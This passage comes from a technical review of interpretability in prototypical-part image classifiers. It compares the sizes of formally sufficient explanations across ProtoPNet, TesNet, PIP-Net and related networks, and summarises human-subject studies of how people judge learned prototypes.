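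The hypersphere method produced larger sets than the triangle inequality on all three datasets where it finished. In the follow-up, the ranking reversed for a ProtoPNet trained on Oxford Flowers, which needed 5,273 pairs with the triangle inequality and 675 with hyperspheres.

### Are these networks less interpretable than their designers claimed?

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading, and that the large sets of prototypes weaken the claim that such networks are interpretable. Their averages don't fully support the first conclusion. Correct predictions on Stanford Cars need 12.3 prototypes on average, so ten or fewer may well be enough for many individual cars. For the less accurate bird network, however, the workshop paper states that ten were never enough.

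Calling ProtoPNet's display of its ten strongest matches "misleading" also assumes that readers take it to guarantee that every image with the same ten matches would get the same class. The display is a correct but partial account of what the network found in the photograph.

A set of facts is minimal by definition if, after removing any one of them, an actual image of another class could still satisfy the rest. The algorithms check only whether the limits on the activations allow another class, and perhaps no image can produce the activations that do. With top-k, for example, the worst case can give one prototype an activation of 3 and a near-identical one an activation of 0, although any patch that resembles the first must resemble the second. The proof of sufficiency is still valid, because limits that are too loose only make the check harder to pass. But a set that is minimal under these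 limits may contain facts that the prediction doesn't need. The published sizes are upper bounds on what a guarantee requires, and the CIFAR-10 result suggests that they can be several times too high.

Conversely, some strange activations may be reachable, because $\mathcal F$ includes every array of pixels, not just photographs, and someone who can alter pixels freely can often produce unusual embeddings. The simplest test would be to look for two real images that have the same ten strongest activations but different predictions. Soria and colleagues use activations to demonstrate the problem in the penguin example, but don't report finding such a pair of images.

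Even a perfect guarantee would cover only the part of the network after the feature extractor. The workshop paper acknowledges that its explanations assume the extractor encodes the image properly. If the extractor maps a patch of snow close to the royal beak prototype in the embedding space, an ALE can prove that the prediction follows from a royal beak even though the image doesn't contain one.

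No one yet has a short guarantee for ProtoPNet's bird predictions. Soria and colleagues concede that it would be dishonest to call a list of hundreds of prototypes interpretable. They put sufficiency ahead of brevity when the two conflict. That choice suits a safety check better than an explanation for a person, who may prefer three good reasons to 217 facts that guarantee the prediction.

### Would separated prototypes make the sets smaller?

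The workshop paper attributes the large sets partly to a "disorganized" embedding space, in which the prototypes of different classes are not clearly separated. For future work, the AAAI paper suggests that training methods could lead to more compact ALEs if they separate the prototypes of different classes or give the space meaningful encodings, as concept whitening does. Soria and colleagues didn't test this. The November 2025 version of the paper cites ProtoPNet as an example of well separated prototypes, although the large sets come from ProtoPNet.

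The triangle inequality clearly supports one part of the suggestion. Suppose a patch lies 0.5 from a prototype of the predicted class, a sparrow. If a rival class's prototype is 0.6 from the sparrow prototype, the patch could be as close as 0.1 to the rival prototype, for a similarity of up to 4.6. If the two prototypes are 3 apart, the patch must be at least 2.5 from the rival prototype, and the similarity can't exceed 0.15. In that case, the patch's distance to the sparrow prototype is enough to rule out a close match with the rival prototype, at least for that patch.

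Separating prototypes within a class can instead enlarge the sufficient set. If two prototypes coincide, a patch's distance from one is also its distance from the other, so a proof needs only one of the two distances. ProtoPNet's repeated wing prototypes therefore make a proof shorter, although they add nothing new to a display. Perpendicular concept vectors like TesNet's could improve the display by making a class's parts more varied, but they remove this saving.

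There is less reason to expect smaller sets from concept whitening. ProtoPNet's ALEs depend on distances, which the rotation step leaves unchanged. The whitening step changes distances by stretching the space, and further training would change the features again, so either could make the sets smaller or larger. Naming the axes might make each fact easier to understand, but it wouldn't reduce the number of facts.

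*Beyond $L_2$* notes that two simpler changes, removing or merging prototypes after training, would shrink every set that guarantees a prediction, whatever the embedding space looks like. The same paper derives limits for cosine similarity and for PIP-Net's softmax, which allows comparison between networks that enforce different kinds of separation.

### Training a network to give small sufficient sets

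Bassan, Eliav and Gur take a more direct approach and train networks to produce small sufficient sets. Their method, sufficient subset training (SST), has no prototypes and no disentangling term. The network has two outputs: the usual prediction and a number between 0 and 1 for each input feature. The features with a number of at least 0.5 form the set $S$. During training, a second pass keeps the features in $S$ as they are, changes the others, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The total loss is

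$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}},$$

where the first term rewards correct predictions, the second penalises a change of prediction in the second pass, and the third adds up the numbers in the second output to keep the set small.

The meaning of "sufficient" depends on how the second pass changes the other features. It can set them to a fixed value such as black, draw them at random, or search for the most damaging changes within a small range. The search comes closest to a formal guarantee, and Bassan and colleagues use it for their main image tests, changing each feature by at most 0.12. They compare SST with three methods that look for sufficient sets after ordinary training. For each dataset, the table gives the average share of the image in the set and the share of test images for which the search failed to change the prediction.

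| Method | MNIST: size | Holds | CIFAR-10: size | Holds | ImageNet: size | Holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 1.42% | 99.3% | 12.99% | 90.4% | 0.46% | 80.9% |
| SIS | 2.35% | 98.1% | 0.87% | 84.6% | 0.15% | 77.3% |
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.5% | 20.88% | 86.5% | 20.29% | 88.9% |
| Gradient search | 40.36% | 97.6% | 60.7% | 92.4% | 78.97% | 90.9% |

SST is clearly best on MNIST, where its sets amount to about 11 of the 784 pixels. On the other two datasets, SIS finds smaller sets and gradient search finds more reliable ones. SST has a much clearer advantage in speed. It produces its set along with the prediction, in about a ten-thousandth of a second on ImageNet, while the other methods take two to four and a half minutes per image. Training SST takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and more when it includes the search for damaging changes. Accuracy rises by 0.15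 percentage points on MNIST, but falls by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and by 4.7 on ImageNet.

These sets are much easier to satisfy than ALEs. The unlisted pixels can change only slightly, so the image stays mostly the same, whereas an ALE must hold for every image that fits its facts. Bassan and colleagues also test sufficiency by trying to break it, rather than proving it. On ImageNet, they break it for 19 per cent of images, and a stronger search might break it for the rest.

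As with the limits for ALEs, the size depends heavily on how the unlisted facts may change. On MNIST, SST's sets cover 0.65 per cent of the image if the other pixels are random, 1.42 per cent if the search chooses their values, and 23.69 per cent if they all turn black. Bassan and colleagues think the last figure is so high because blacked-out images look nothing like the ones a network normally receives. The size also depends on the weight $\xi$. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the sets settle at half the image, apparently because the second output then barely changes from its random starting values, about half of which exceed the threshold.

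SST shows that training can shorten sufficient sets without changing the directions of the embedding space. The shorter sets are still hard to read, since 0.46 per cent of a 224-by-224 image is about 230 pixels, and a pixel has no meaning of its own. A designer could apply a similar penalty to prototypes. Each rival class's worst-case lead is a simple sum of weights and limits, so it could be added to ProtoPNet's training loss to favour predictions that a few activations are enough to guarantee. Neither group has reported trying this.

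## Explanation sizes compared across four kinds of network

In August 2026, Soria and colleagues extended abductive latent explanations, which they had defined for ProtoPNet, to networks with other similarity measures. They trained four designs on Oxford Flowers, Oxford Pets and CUB: ProtoPNet, TesNet, PIP-Net, and a ProtoPNet variant that stores each prototype as a Gaussian distribution instead of a point. If separating concepts makes guaranteed explanations smaller, TesNet and PIP-Net should need smaller sufficient sets than ProtoPNet. Both need smaller sets on CUB, the bird dataset, but TesNet needs a larger set than ProtoPNet on Oxford Flowers.

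The top-k method lists prototypes in order of activation until no other class can win. It works with any similarity measure, so it allows the most direct comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the average number of prototypes needed. The ± values are presumably standard deviations over images.

| Network | Flowers: accuracy | Needed | Pets: accuracy | Needed | CUB: accuracy | Needed |
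|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.8 | 199 ± 254 | 89.3 | 99 ± 72 | 83.9 | 314 ± 218 |
| TesNet | 81.9 | 295 ± 166 | 93.2 | 16 ± 18 | 86.8 | 58 ± 156 |
| Gaussian | 72.8 | 257 ± 237 | 87.5 | 63 ± 34 | 81.4 | 95 ± 211 |
| PIP-Net | 80.5 | 135 ± 29 | 88.7 | 131 ± 13 | 82.7 | 18 ± 38 |
| ProtoPool | | | | | 82.5 | 67 ± 44 |

TesNet's explanation size on Pets is 4.4 ± 4.8 per cent of its 370 prototypes, ten for each of the 37 breeds. ProtoPool, which lets classes share prototypes, is in the table only for CUB because Soria and colleagues didn't manage to train it on the other two datasets.

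TesNet needs about 1.5 times as many prototypes as ProtoPNet on Flowers, but only a sixth as many on Pets and less than a fifth as many on CUB. PIP-Net has the shortest explanations on Flowers and CUB and the longest on Pets.

Some of these averages are far from the size of almost any individual explanation. TesNet's 58 ± 156 on CUB must come from a very skewed distribution, since no explanation can have fewer than one prototype. The mean and spread would be similar if nine out of ten birds needed 9 prototypes and the tenth needed 500. TesNet misclassifies 13 per cent of the birds, and wrong predictions needed larger sets in the earlier study, so errors may account for many of the largest explanations. ProtoPNet's 314 ± 218 is less skewed, which suggests that it usually needs many prototypes. The gap between the two networks may therefore be even wider for a typical bird than the averages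 indicate.

Top-k explanations don't depend on the angles between prototypes, so disentangling can shorten them only by changing the activations. Suppose a sparrow in a photograph has almost the same wing as a rival species. If all ten of the rival's prototypes show that wing, all ten match strongly and the list has to include them. If they show ten different parts, perhaps only one ranks near the top. Duplicates can therefore lengthen a top-k list, although they reduce the number of facts needed when the explanation consists of patch-prototype pairs.

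### Limits on a cosine

The pair-based methods use geometry, and they need a new inequality for TesNet because one minus the cosine doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. For three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, it is 0.29 for each neighbouring pair and 1 for the outer pair, which is more than 0.29 + 0.29.

Angles themselves do obey the triangle inequality. If a patch $z$ has a cosine of $s$ with a stated prototype, and that prototype has a cosine of $c$ with another prototype $p_k$, then

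$$sc - \sqrt{(1-s^2)(1-c^2)} \;\le\; z\cdot p_k \;\le\; sc + \sqrt{(1-s^2)(1-c^2)} .$$

*A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (Schubert, 2021) compares six such limits and finds that this one is the tightest possible. Converting cosines into straight-line distances first also gives a valid limit, but a looser one. In the worst case, it gives a lower limit of −7, although cosine similarity can't go below −1.

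The next table shows what a stated similarity to one prototype implies about the similarity to a second, both when the two prototypes are perpendicular and when their cosine is 0.9.

| Patch's similarity to the stated prototype | Second prototype perpendicular | Second prototype correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.44 to 0.44 | 0.62 to 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.87 to 0.87 | 0.07 to 0.83 |
| 0.2 | −0.98 to 0.98 | −0.25 to 0.61 |

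The range is always wider for the perpendicular prototype. But a proof mainly needs low upper limits on the prototypes of rival classes, and after a close match the perpendicular prototype's upper limit is 0.44, compared with 1 for the correlated prototype. Below a similarity of about 0.53, the correlated prototype has the lower limit, and at 0.2 the statement puts almost no limit on a perpendicular prototype.

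Weak matches matter because a proof has to limit how closely a rival's prototype can match every patch, including patches of leaves or sky that don't closely resemble any prototype. When prototypes are perpendicular, a single statement about such a patch is nearly useless for setting that limit. This may partly explain why the method needed 10,438 pairs for TesNet on Flowers, almost two thirds of all pairs.

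Several statements about the same patch can do much better together. All directions within a given angle of a prototype form a cap on the sphere, and a patch with two known angles lies where two caps meet. Soria and colleagues enclose this overlap in a single smaller cap, much as they enclose intersecting spheres for ProtoPNet. If the patch is at angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ from two prototypes that are $d$ apart, the new cap's centre lies on the arc through both prototypes at an angle $\alpha$ from the first, and its radius is $r$:

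$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\cos\theta_2 - \cos\theta_1\cos d}{\cos\theta_1 \sin d}, \qquad \cos r = \frac{\cos\theta_1}{\cos\alpha} .$$

For perpendicular prototypes this reduces to Pythagoras's theorem. If a patch of length one has similarities $s_1, s_2, \dots$ to stated prototypes that are all perpendicular, its similarity to any further perpendicular prototype is at most

$$\sqrt{1 - s_1^2 - s_2^2 - \dots}$$

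One similarity of 0.6 leaves an upper limit of 0.80. A second similarity of 0.6, to a perpendicular prototype, lowers the limit to 0.53. If the two prototypes instead had a cosine of 0.9 with each other, the second similarity would lower the limit only to 0.79, because it would mostly repeat the first. This is the strongest geometric argument for disentangling as a way to shorten proofs, since perpendicular prototypes each supply separate information about a patch. The benefit is largest when all the stated prototypes are perpendicular, but TesNet's losses enforce this only within a class. Replacing the prototype vectors with real patches may also make them less perpendicular.

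These limits also require patches of length one, so the proofs cover a TesNet that compares directions only.

### PIP-Net's softmax and its sparse weights

PIP-Net has no stored vectors and so no angles to work with, but its softmax makes the values at each patch add up to one. Every value that an explanation states leaves less for the others. For an unlisted prototype $k$, the activation is at most

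$$\overline a_k = \max_l \Big( 1 - \sum_{j \in E_l} \hat z_{l,j} \Big),$$

where $E_l$ is the set of prototypes whose values the explanation states for patch $l$.

Of the two made-up patches in the earlier description of PIP-Net, the clear one had 0.97 on dimension 3, and the unclear one had 0.64 on dimension 3 and 0.24 on dimension 1. Stating only the two values for dimension 3 leaves 0.03 for all other dimensions at the clear patch and 0.36 at the unclear one. The least clear patch determines the limit for the whole image, so any other prototype could have an activation of up to 0.36. Stating the 0.24 as well lowers the limit to 0.12 for dimensions 2 and 4.

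If a patch has a softmax value of 0.9 for one prototype, every other prototype can score at most 0.1 there. A cosine of 0.9 still allows up to 0.44 for a prototype perpendicular to the first, and up to 1 for a closely correlated one. PIP-Net's kind of separation can therefore lead directly to short proofs, because a patch that belongs almost entirely to one dimension needs about one stated fact. The length of the proof depends on how clearly patches belong to dimensions, not on what the dimensions mean, so the proof is equally short if that dimension responds to both suns and dogs.

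The second method for PIP-Net uses the final layer, which Nauta and colleagues compare to a sparse scoring sheet. The explanation starts with the activations of all prototypes that have a non-zero weight for the predicted class, which together give that class's exact score. The method then calculates how much each rival class could score if every unlisted prototype had an activation of 1, the highest possible. While any rival could still win, the method adds to the explanation the activation that most lowers the strongest rival's possible score.

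In the earlier woodpecker example, the red cap, barred back and white rump give the woodpecker 3.0 points. The starling gets 0.8 points for the barred back, and a yellow bill could add 3.0, bringing its total to 3.8. A fourth fact, that the yellow bill has an activation of only 0.2, lowers that total to 1.4 and completes the proof. Top-k also needs four facts, but it starts with the blue sky, which has the highest activation but no weight for either bird, and does not include the white rump.

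That difference may explain PIP-Net's long top-k lists on Pets. If a photograph clearly activates a hundred dimensions for grass, carpets and fur, top-k has to list them all before it reaches low activations. The sparse-weight method skips dimensions that have no weight for the relevant classes. It needs 30 activations on Pets and 103 on Flowers, compared with 131 and 135 for top-k. On CUB, top-k needs fewer, with 18 activations, while the sparse-weight sets contain 28.1 per cent of the prototypes, or about 216 if the network has 768, as it does on the other datasets.

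The sparse-weight sizes of 30, 103 and 216 are close to the numbers of classes (37, 102 and 200), which fits how the method works. It assumes that every unlisted part is fully present, so most rivals stay possible until the explanation states that at least one of their parts is missing or faint. Top-k can rule out many rivals at once, because a low activation at the end of the list caps all the unlisted ones. For a bird, the sparse-weight explanation would contain a handful of reasons for the species and around two hundred facts about rivals' parts.

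Soria and colleagues report that PIP-Net has the smallest sets on all three datasets, between 18 and 103 prototypes, but on Pets TesNet averages 16 and PIP-Net 30. They conclude that non-negative, sparse heads are inherently better suited to formal proofs. The reasoning is sound, because a rival class with five small weights can't gain many points from unlisted prototypes. However, TesNet gets its smaller sets on Pets without a head like PIP-Net's.

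### Counting pairs as a share of all possible pairs

The Gaussian variant uses the same distance limits as ProtoPNet after a change of scale. Each prototype has a centre and a spread $\sigma$, and similarity falls with distance from the centre, measured in spreads. Suppose a patch lies two spreads from a prototype with $\sigma = 0.5$, an ordinary distance of 1, and a second prototype's centre is 4 away from the first centre. The patch is then between 3 and 5 from the second centre. If the second prototype also has a spread of 0.5, that is 6 to 10 spreads, far too many for a good match. If its spread is 2, the distance is only 1.5 to 2.5 spreads, so the proof rules out little.

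The table shows the average number of patch-prototype pairs for each network and method. The percentages are what Soria and colleagues call *relative size*, the number of pairs divided by the number of all possible pairs.

| Network and method | Flowers: pairs | Relative size | Pets: pairs | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, triangle inequality | 5,273 | 32.3% | 7,869 | 43.4% |
| ProtoPNet, hyperspheres | 675 | 4.1% | 733 | 4.0% |
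| TesNet, cosine triangle inequality | 10,438 | 64.0% | about 1,760 | 9.7% |
| TesNet, spherical caps | 187 | 1.1% | about 580 | 3.2% |
| Gaussian, triangle inequality | 1,022 | 6.3% | 1,215 | 6.7% |
| Gaussian, hyperspheres | 931 | 5.7% | 1,126 | 6.2% |
| PIP-Net, softmax | 250 | 0.2% | 190 | 0.1% |

With spherical caps, TesNet needs fewer pairs than ProtoPNet or the Gaussian network on both datasets, as expected from the argument about separate information. But on Flowers, switching between TesNet's two methods changes the number of pairs 56-fold for the same trained network, far more than the networks differ from each other when each uses its better method. TesNet's proofs also have an advantage because they use the fact that every patch has length one, while ProtoPNet's proofs have no comparable fact about where a patch can lie.

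Pair counts can also vary greatly between networks of the same design. With the triangle inequality, the earlier study's ProtoPNet on Flowers needed 395 pairs for correct predictions and 974 for wrong ones. The new ProtoPNet has the same numbers of patches and prototypes and is more accurate, but it needs 5,273 pairs on average.

On CUB, both pair-based methods ran out of time for TesNet and for the Gaussian network. TesNet therefore has no pair count on the dataset where its top-k lists are much shorter than ProtoPNet's. Using hyperspheres, ProtoPNet finished with 1,349 pairs, taking an average of 41 minutes per image.

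Soria and colleagues introduced relative size because a raw count means different things in different methods. They divide the raw count by the number of prototypes for top-k and sparse weights, and by the number of patches times the number of prototypes for pairs. They consider relative size a more robust indicator of a design's interpretability than raw counts alone.

Relative size measures how much of the available information a proof uses. It is a poor guide to how much a person has to read, because the same number of pairs gives a smaller relative size when the network has more possible pairs. On Flowers, PIP-Net's explanation has 250 pairs and TesNet's has 187, yet PIP-Net's relative size is about a sixth of TesNet's. TesNet has 16,320 possible pairs (16 patches times 1,020 prototypes). PIP-Net has a much finer grid and, judging by the percentages, at least 100,000 possible pairs.

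For these methods, relative size also equals the average number of pairs per patch divided by the number of prototypes. PIP-Net's relative size of 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, with 768 prototypes, means between one and two pairs per patch, which is close to the minimum of one. TesNet's spherical caps need about twelve pairs per patch on both datasets. PIP-Net's clear patches therefore keep the proof for each patch small, but its fine grid has so many patches that the total is about two hundred pairs per image.

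ProtoPool shows the same problem with top-k. Its 67 activations on CUB are 30.5 per cent of its prototypes, so it has about 220 prototypes. ProtoPNet's 314 activations are 15.7 per cent of its prototypes, if it has ten per species. By relative size, ProtoPNet's explanation is about half as large as ProtoPool's, although it is almost five times as long. Pruning could also make the measure worse without changing any explanation. Removing 1,000 of TesNet's 2,000 bird prototypes would double the relative size from 2.9 to 5.8 per cent if the average stayed at 58.

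The study's text and tables are also inconsistent about which explanation is smallest on Flowers. In the text it is TesNet's, with 187 pairs, but the table lists 103 activations for PIP-Net's sparse-weight method. Soria and colleagues may have meant only the methods that count pairs, among which 187 is the smallest number.

### Other differences between the networks

In the top-k results, TesNet needs more prototypes than ProtoPNet on Flowers, where it is slightly less accurate, and fewer on Pets and CUB, where it is more accurate, so accuracy may explain part of the difference. Fewer errors alone would have little effect on the average. In the earlier ProtoPNet study, wrong predictions on CUB needed 135 more prototypes than correct ones, so turning 2.9 per cent of all predictions from wrong to right would lower the average by about 4, compared with the observed difference of 256. But a more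 accurate network may also make its correct predictions by larger margins, and predictions with larger margins are easier to guarantee.

The Gaussian network complicates this explanation. It is less accurate than ProtoPNet on all three datasets, but like TesNet, it needs fewer prototypes on Pets and CUB and more on Flowers. Soria and colleagues describe it as changing how ProtoPNet measures similarity, without adding anything to make prototypes perpendicular. If changing the similarity measure can produce this pattern on its own, TesNet's results are not evidence that perpendicular prototypes caused it. On CUB, all the alternatives have shorter lists than ProtoPNet, including two that weren't designed to disentangle anything, so something about ProtoPNet itself may make its lists unusually long.

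The similarity measure can affect top-k even if no vector moves, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose all patches and prototypes have length one, and each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. Five of the predicted class's ten prototypes match at a squared distance of 0.1, and the other five at 1. The rival class has no prototypes on the list yet.

| | ProtoPNet's similarity | Cosine similarity |
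|---|---|---|
| Each of the five close matches | 2.40 | 0.95 |
| Each of the five weak matches | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Lowest possible value if unlisted | 0 | −1 |
| Score that the close matches guarantee | 12.0 | −0.25 |
| Activation at which the list can stop | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Squared distance at that point | 0.43 | 1 |

With ProtoPNet's similarity, the five close matches guarantee 12 points, so the list can stop once ten unlisted prototypes can't add up to 12. With cosine similarity, each unlisted prototype could lower the score by up to 1, so the list must include most of the weak matches. Prototypes of other classes at squared distances between 0.43 and 1 therefore lengthen only the cosine list. Here the similarity measure makes TesNet's explanation longer. In a trained network it could make the explanation longer or shorter, since training adapts the whole space to the measure.

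Separate evidence indicates that the similarity measure matters. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (Moffett, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing Euclidean distance with cosine similarity raises accuracy in five designs, including ProtoPNet and TesNet. In the original ProtoPNet, this change alone makes accuracy and sparsity competitive with the best prototypical-part networks on many feature extractors and datasets. Soria and colleagues cite this work as showing that cosine similarity is the main reason for such networks' high accuracy. Their comparison doesn't include a ProtoPNet with cosine similarity, so it can't separate the effect of TesNet's similarity measure from that of its disentangling losses.

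The number of prototypes also varies. PIP-Net has 768 on both Flowers and Pets, while ProtoPNet has 1,020 on Flowers and 370 on Pets. This difference matters most on CUB, where Willard and colleagues reduced a ProtoPNet to 253 prototypes. That network could never need more than 253 to guarantee a prediction, which is already fewer than the average of 314 for the full-sized one. Soria and colleagues tested all their networks without pruning. The feature extractors probably differ too. PIP-Net's 768 dimensions match the ConvNeXt-tiny network that Nauta and colleagues used, and its grid is much finer than those of the other networks.

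Retraining alone also changes the results. The earlier study used top-k on ProtoPNets trained on the same three datasets:

| Dataset | Earlier ProtoPNet: accuracy | Needed | Later ProtoPNet: accuracy | Needed | Later TesNet: needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 72 | 288 | 82.8 | 199 | 295 |
| Pets | 82 | 78 | 89.3 | 99 | 16 |
| CUB | 84 | 239 | 83.9 | 314 | 58 |

On CUB, the two ProtoPNets have almost the same accuracy but differ by 75 prototypes. On Pets, the more accurate ProtoPNet needs more prototypes. On Flowers, the two ProtoPNets differ by 89, nearly as much as the later one differs from TesNet (96), so TesNet's worse result there may have little to do with its design. On Pets and CUB, the gap between TesNet and either ProtoPNet is several times the gap between the two ProtoPNets. Those larger gaps are unlikely to come from chance variation in training, but any of the differences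 between TesNet's design and ProtoPNet's could explain them.

Separating the causes would require comparing TesNet with a version trained without its two disentangling losses, which Soria and colleagues didn't train. Wang and colleagues trained such versions to compare accuracy, and the one without either loss already had more than half of TesNet's advantage on birds. Running top-k on the versions with and without the losses, using only photographs that both classify correctly, would keep the similarity measure, the feature extractor and the number of prototypes the same. Top-k took about two seconds per bird for TesNet, so the comparison would take little computation once the networks are trained.

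## What people make of the learned concepts

On CUB, PIP-Net needs 18 prototypes on average to guarantee a prediction by the top-k method. A person can read a list that long, but it explains little if the reader thinks a prototype shows a wing when the network responded to the branch behind it. Researchers have studied this problem by asking people and by computing scores from photographs with labelled parts. Most of the studies with people date from 2021 to 2023, and the networks they covered are less accurate than newer designs.

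### How many concepts people can check

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three groups looked at photographs of scenes and ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 labelled concepts, such as "bed" or "lamp", they could find. The web page calculated a score for each of four scene types from the ticks, and the type with the highest score counted as the participant's prediction of the network's answer. A fourth group saw example images of each type instead of concepts.

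| Explanation | Median time per image | Share of present concepts found | Network's answer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | | 60.0% |

Longer lists of concepts made people slower and more likely to miss some, but hardly affected how often they identified the network's answer. The researchers used only photographs for which the annotators' labels led to that answer, so anyone who ticked the same concepts as the annotators would have scored 100 per cent. People fell short of that by more than a third because they and the annotators disagreed about what was in the picture, even with ordinary household objects.

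Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, knowing how often each version reproduced the network's answer. Eighty-two per cent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32. This limit reflects what participants preferred more than what they could manage, since recognition had already dropped between 8 and 16 concepts and nobody had to work through more than 32. PIP-Net's 18 prototypes for a bird fall within the limit and ProtoPNet's 314 far exceed it, although judging a weak match with an unnamed prototype is probably harder than looking for a named object such as a lamp.

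The experiment varied the length of the list but not the embedding space, so it is evidence only about explanation size. Ramaswamy and colleagues also learned directions for 32 concepts twice, from two different collections of labelled photographs. Both sets of directions worked well for recognising the concepts, but the average cosine between the two directions for the same concept was below 0.1. The researchers also used both collections to name 123 coordinates of a scene classifier, and 60 got very different names. For example, one was named "pool table" using the first collection and "horse" using the second. Concept whitening also chooses its axes from example images, so its labels may depend on the examples in the same way, though they didn't test this.

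### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people notice a network's mistakes. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, on ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, and GradCAM and BagNet, two methods that colour the important regions of an image. They hid the species names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

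In one task, participants saw ProtoPNet's explanation for a single prediction and judged whether the prediction was right. They accepted 73.2 per cent of the correct predictions, but also 53.6 per cent of the wrong ones. If the network were right 80 per cent of the time, someone who accepted its predictions only when the explanation was convincing would find that about 85 per cent of those they accepted were correct, but they would reject more than a quarter of its correct predictions.

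In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four species and picked the species they thought was correct. When the model had classified the photograph correctly, they succeeded 54.5 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet, 71.2 per cent with GradCAM and 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Kim and colleagues tested only GradCAM and BagNet on wrong predictions in this task, and success fell to 26.4 per cent for GradCAM and 32.0 per cent for BagNet.

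Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the matching region, and compared the ratings with the networks' scores. For ProtoTree the correlation was 0.06, so the two were practically unrelated. The evidence for ProtoPNet is weaker than they suggest. Agreement would have appeared as a negative correlation, and they found −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, neither significant. The reported p-values are consistent with a comparison of only ten points, which is too few to rule out moderate agreement.

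Neither ProtoPNet nor ProtoTree has a term that disentangles its prototypes, so these results concern prototypes in general. People still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a network without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### How people rated TesNet's prototypes

Davoodi and colleagues included TesNet, which *HIVE* did not cover, in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (journal version in *Scientific Reports*, December 2023). They objected that *HIVE* asked for fine-grained ratings, hid the activation values, and marked prototypes with rectangles that can cover more than the activated region. They instead outlined the strongly activated region and mostly asked people to choose between two options.

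The study covered six part-prototype networks, all with the same feature extractor, ResNet18, and trained on CUB, Stanford Cars and a set of seven classes of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. It also included ACE, which finds concepts by clustering pieces of images. Participants had to pass a qualification test without a mistake, and every batch of ten questions contained two with known answers.

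Participants compared 1,104 pairs of prototypes and picked the clearer one in each pair. For another 1,304 pairs, they could also answer "both" or "none", which shows whether a prototype was acceptable on its own. The researchers then repeated both versions, with 1,156 and 1,984 pairs respectively, but asked whether the region that a prototype activates in a new photograph looks like the prototype. In a final task with 607 explanations, participants guessed the network's prediction from its ten most activated prototypes. The table gives the results in per cent.

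| Method | Clearer prototype | Acceptable prototype | Better match | Acceptable match | Prediction guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 73.3 | 95.2 | 71.9 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 63.6 | 89.6 | 51.9 | 35.0 | |
| ProtoPNet | 51.7 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 47.4 | 61.1 | 48.3 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| SPARROW | 38.7 | 51.8 | 43.9 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38.0 | 60.3 | 46.1 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
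| ACE | 37.6 | 53.3 | 22.6 | 30.6 | |

People preferred TesNet's prototypes to ProtoPNet's in 69.5 per cent of direct comparisons. But the quality they judged was fairly basic. The instructions for the absolute version defined a good region as one that contains only relevant, identifying parts of the subject. A prototype can meet this definition by showing a piece of the bird without any background, even if nobody could say which feature of that piece the network uses.

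Every method did poorly on matching. Even for TesNet, people found fewer than half of the matches acceptable. In direct comparisons of matches, people chose TesNet and ProtoPNet about equally often (49.6 and 50.4 per cent). Whatever makes TesNet's prototypes clearer doesn't seem to bring its measure of similarity closer to a person's.

The high scores for guessing the prediction are less impressive than they look, because each prototype came with its class number and a relative confidence. A participant could add up the confidences for each class without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also left out every photograph for which using only the ten prototypes would have changed the prediction. ProtoPool did badly because its prototypes belong to several classes.

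Davoodi and colleagues credit TesNet's transparent embedding space for its good prototypes, but the other rows of the table don't support a general link with disentangling. SPARROW has a training term that reduces the angular similarity between prototypes, and Deformable ProtoPNet makes all the prototype parts within a class perpendicular. People found the prototypes of both less clear than those of the original ProtoPNet. Davoodi and colleagues blame other features of these designs, because another of SPARROW's terms draws prototypes towards frequent background patches and Deformable ProtoPNet's regions are very small. ProtoTree came second without any disentangling term. TesNet's success might also come from its dot product, which favours patches with long vectors, if patches on the bird tend to have longer vectors than background patches. The study didn't test TesNet without its disentangling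 losses, so it can't show whether they improved the prototypes.

### Does the highlighted region produce the match?

People can judge only the region that the display marks, and the network may have used other pixels. According to Kim and colleagues, an earlier paper by Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the similarity ProtoPNet computes differs from similarity in meaning, and that someone can exploit the difference by altering images. Even JPEG compression, which people barely notice, can disturb the matches.

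Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this concern in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each CUB test photograph, they find the most activated prototype and draw the usual box around the region that it activates. An algorithm then changes the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, each chosen to weaken the activation. If the match depended only on the region in the box, these changes would not affect the activation.

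The table shows their results with ResNet34 as the feature extractor. The box shift is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them. Overtaking prototypes are those of other classes that become more activated than the original prototype.

| Network | Box shift | Activation lost | Prototypes that overtake | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
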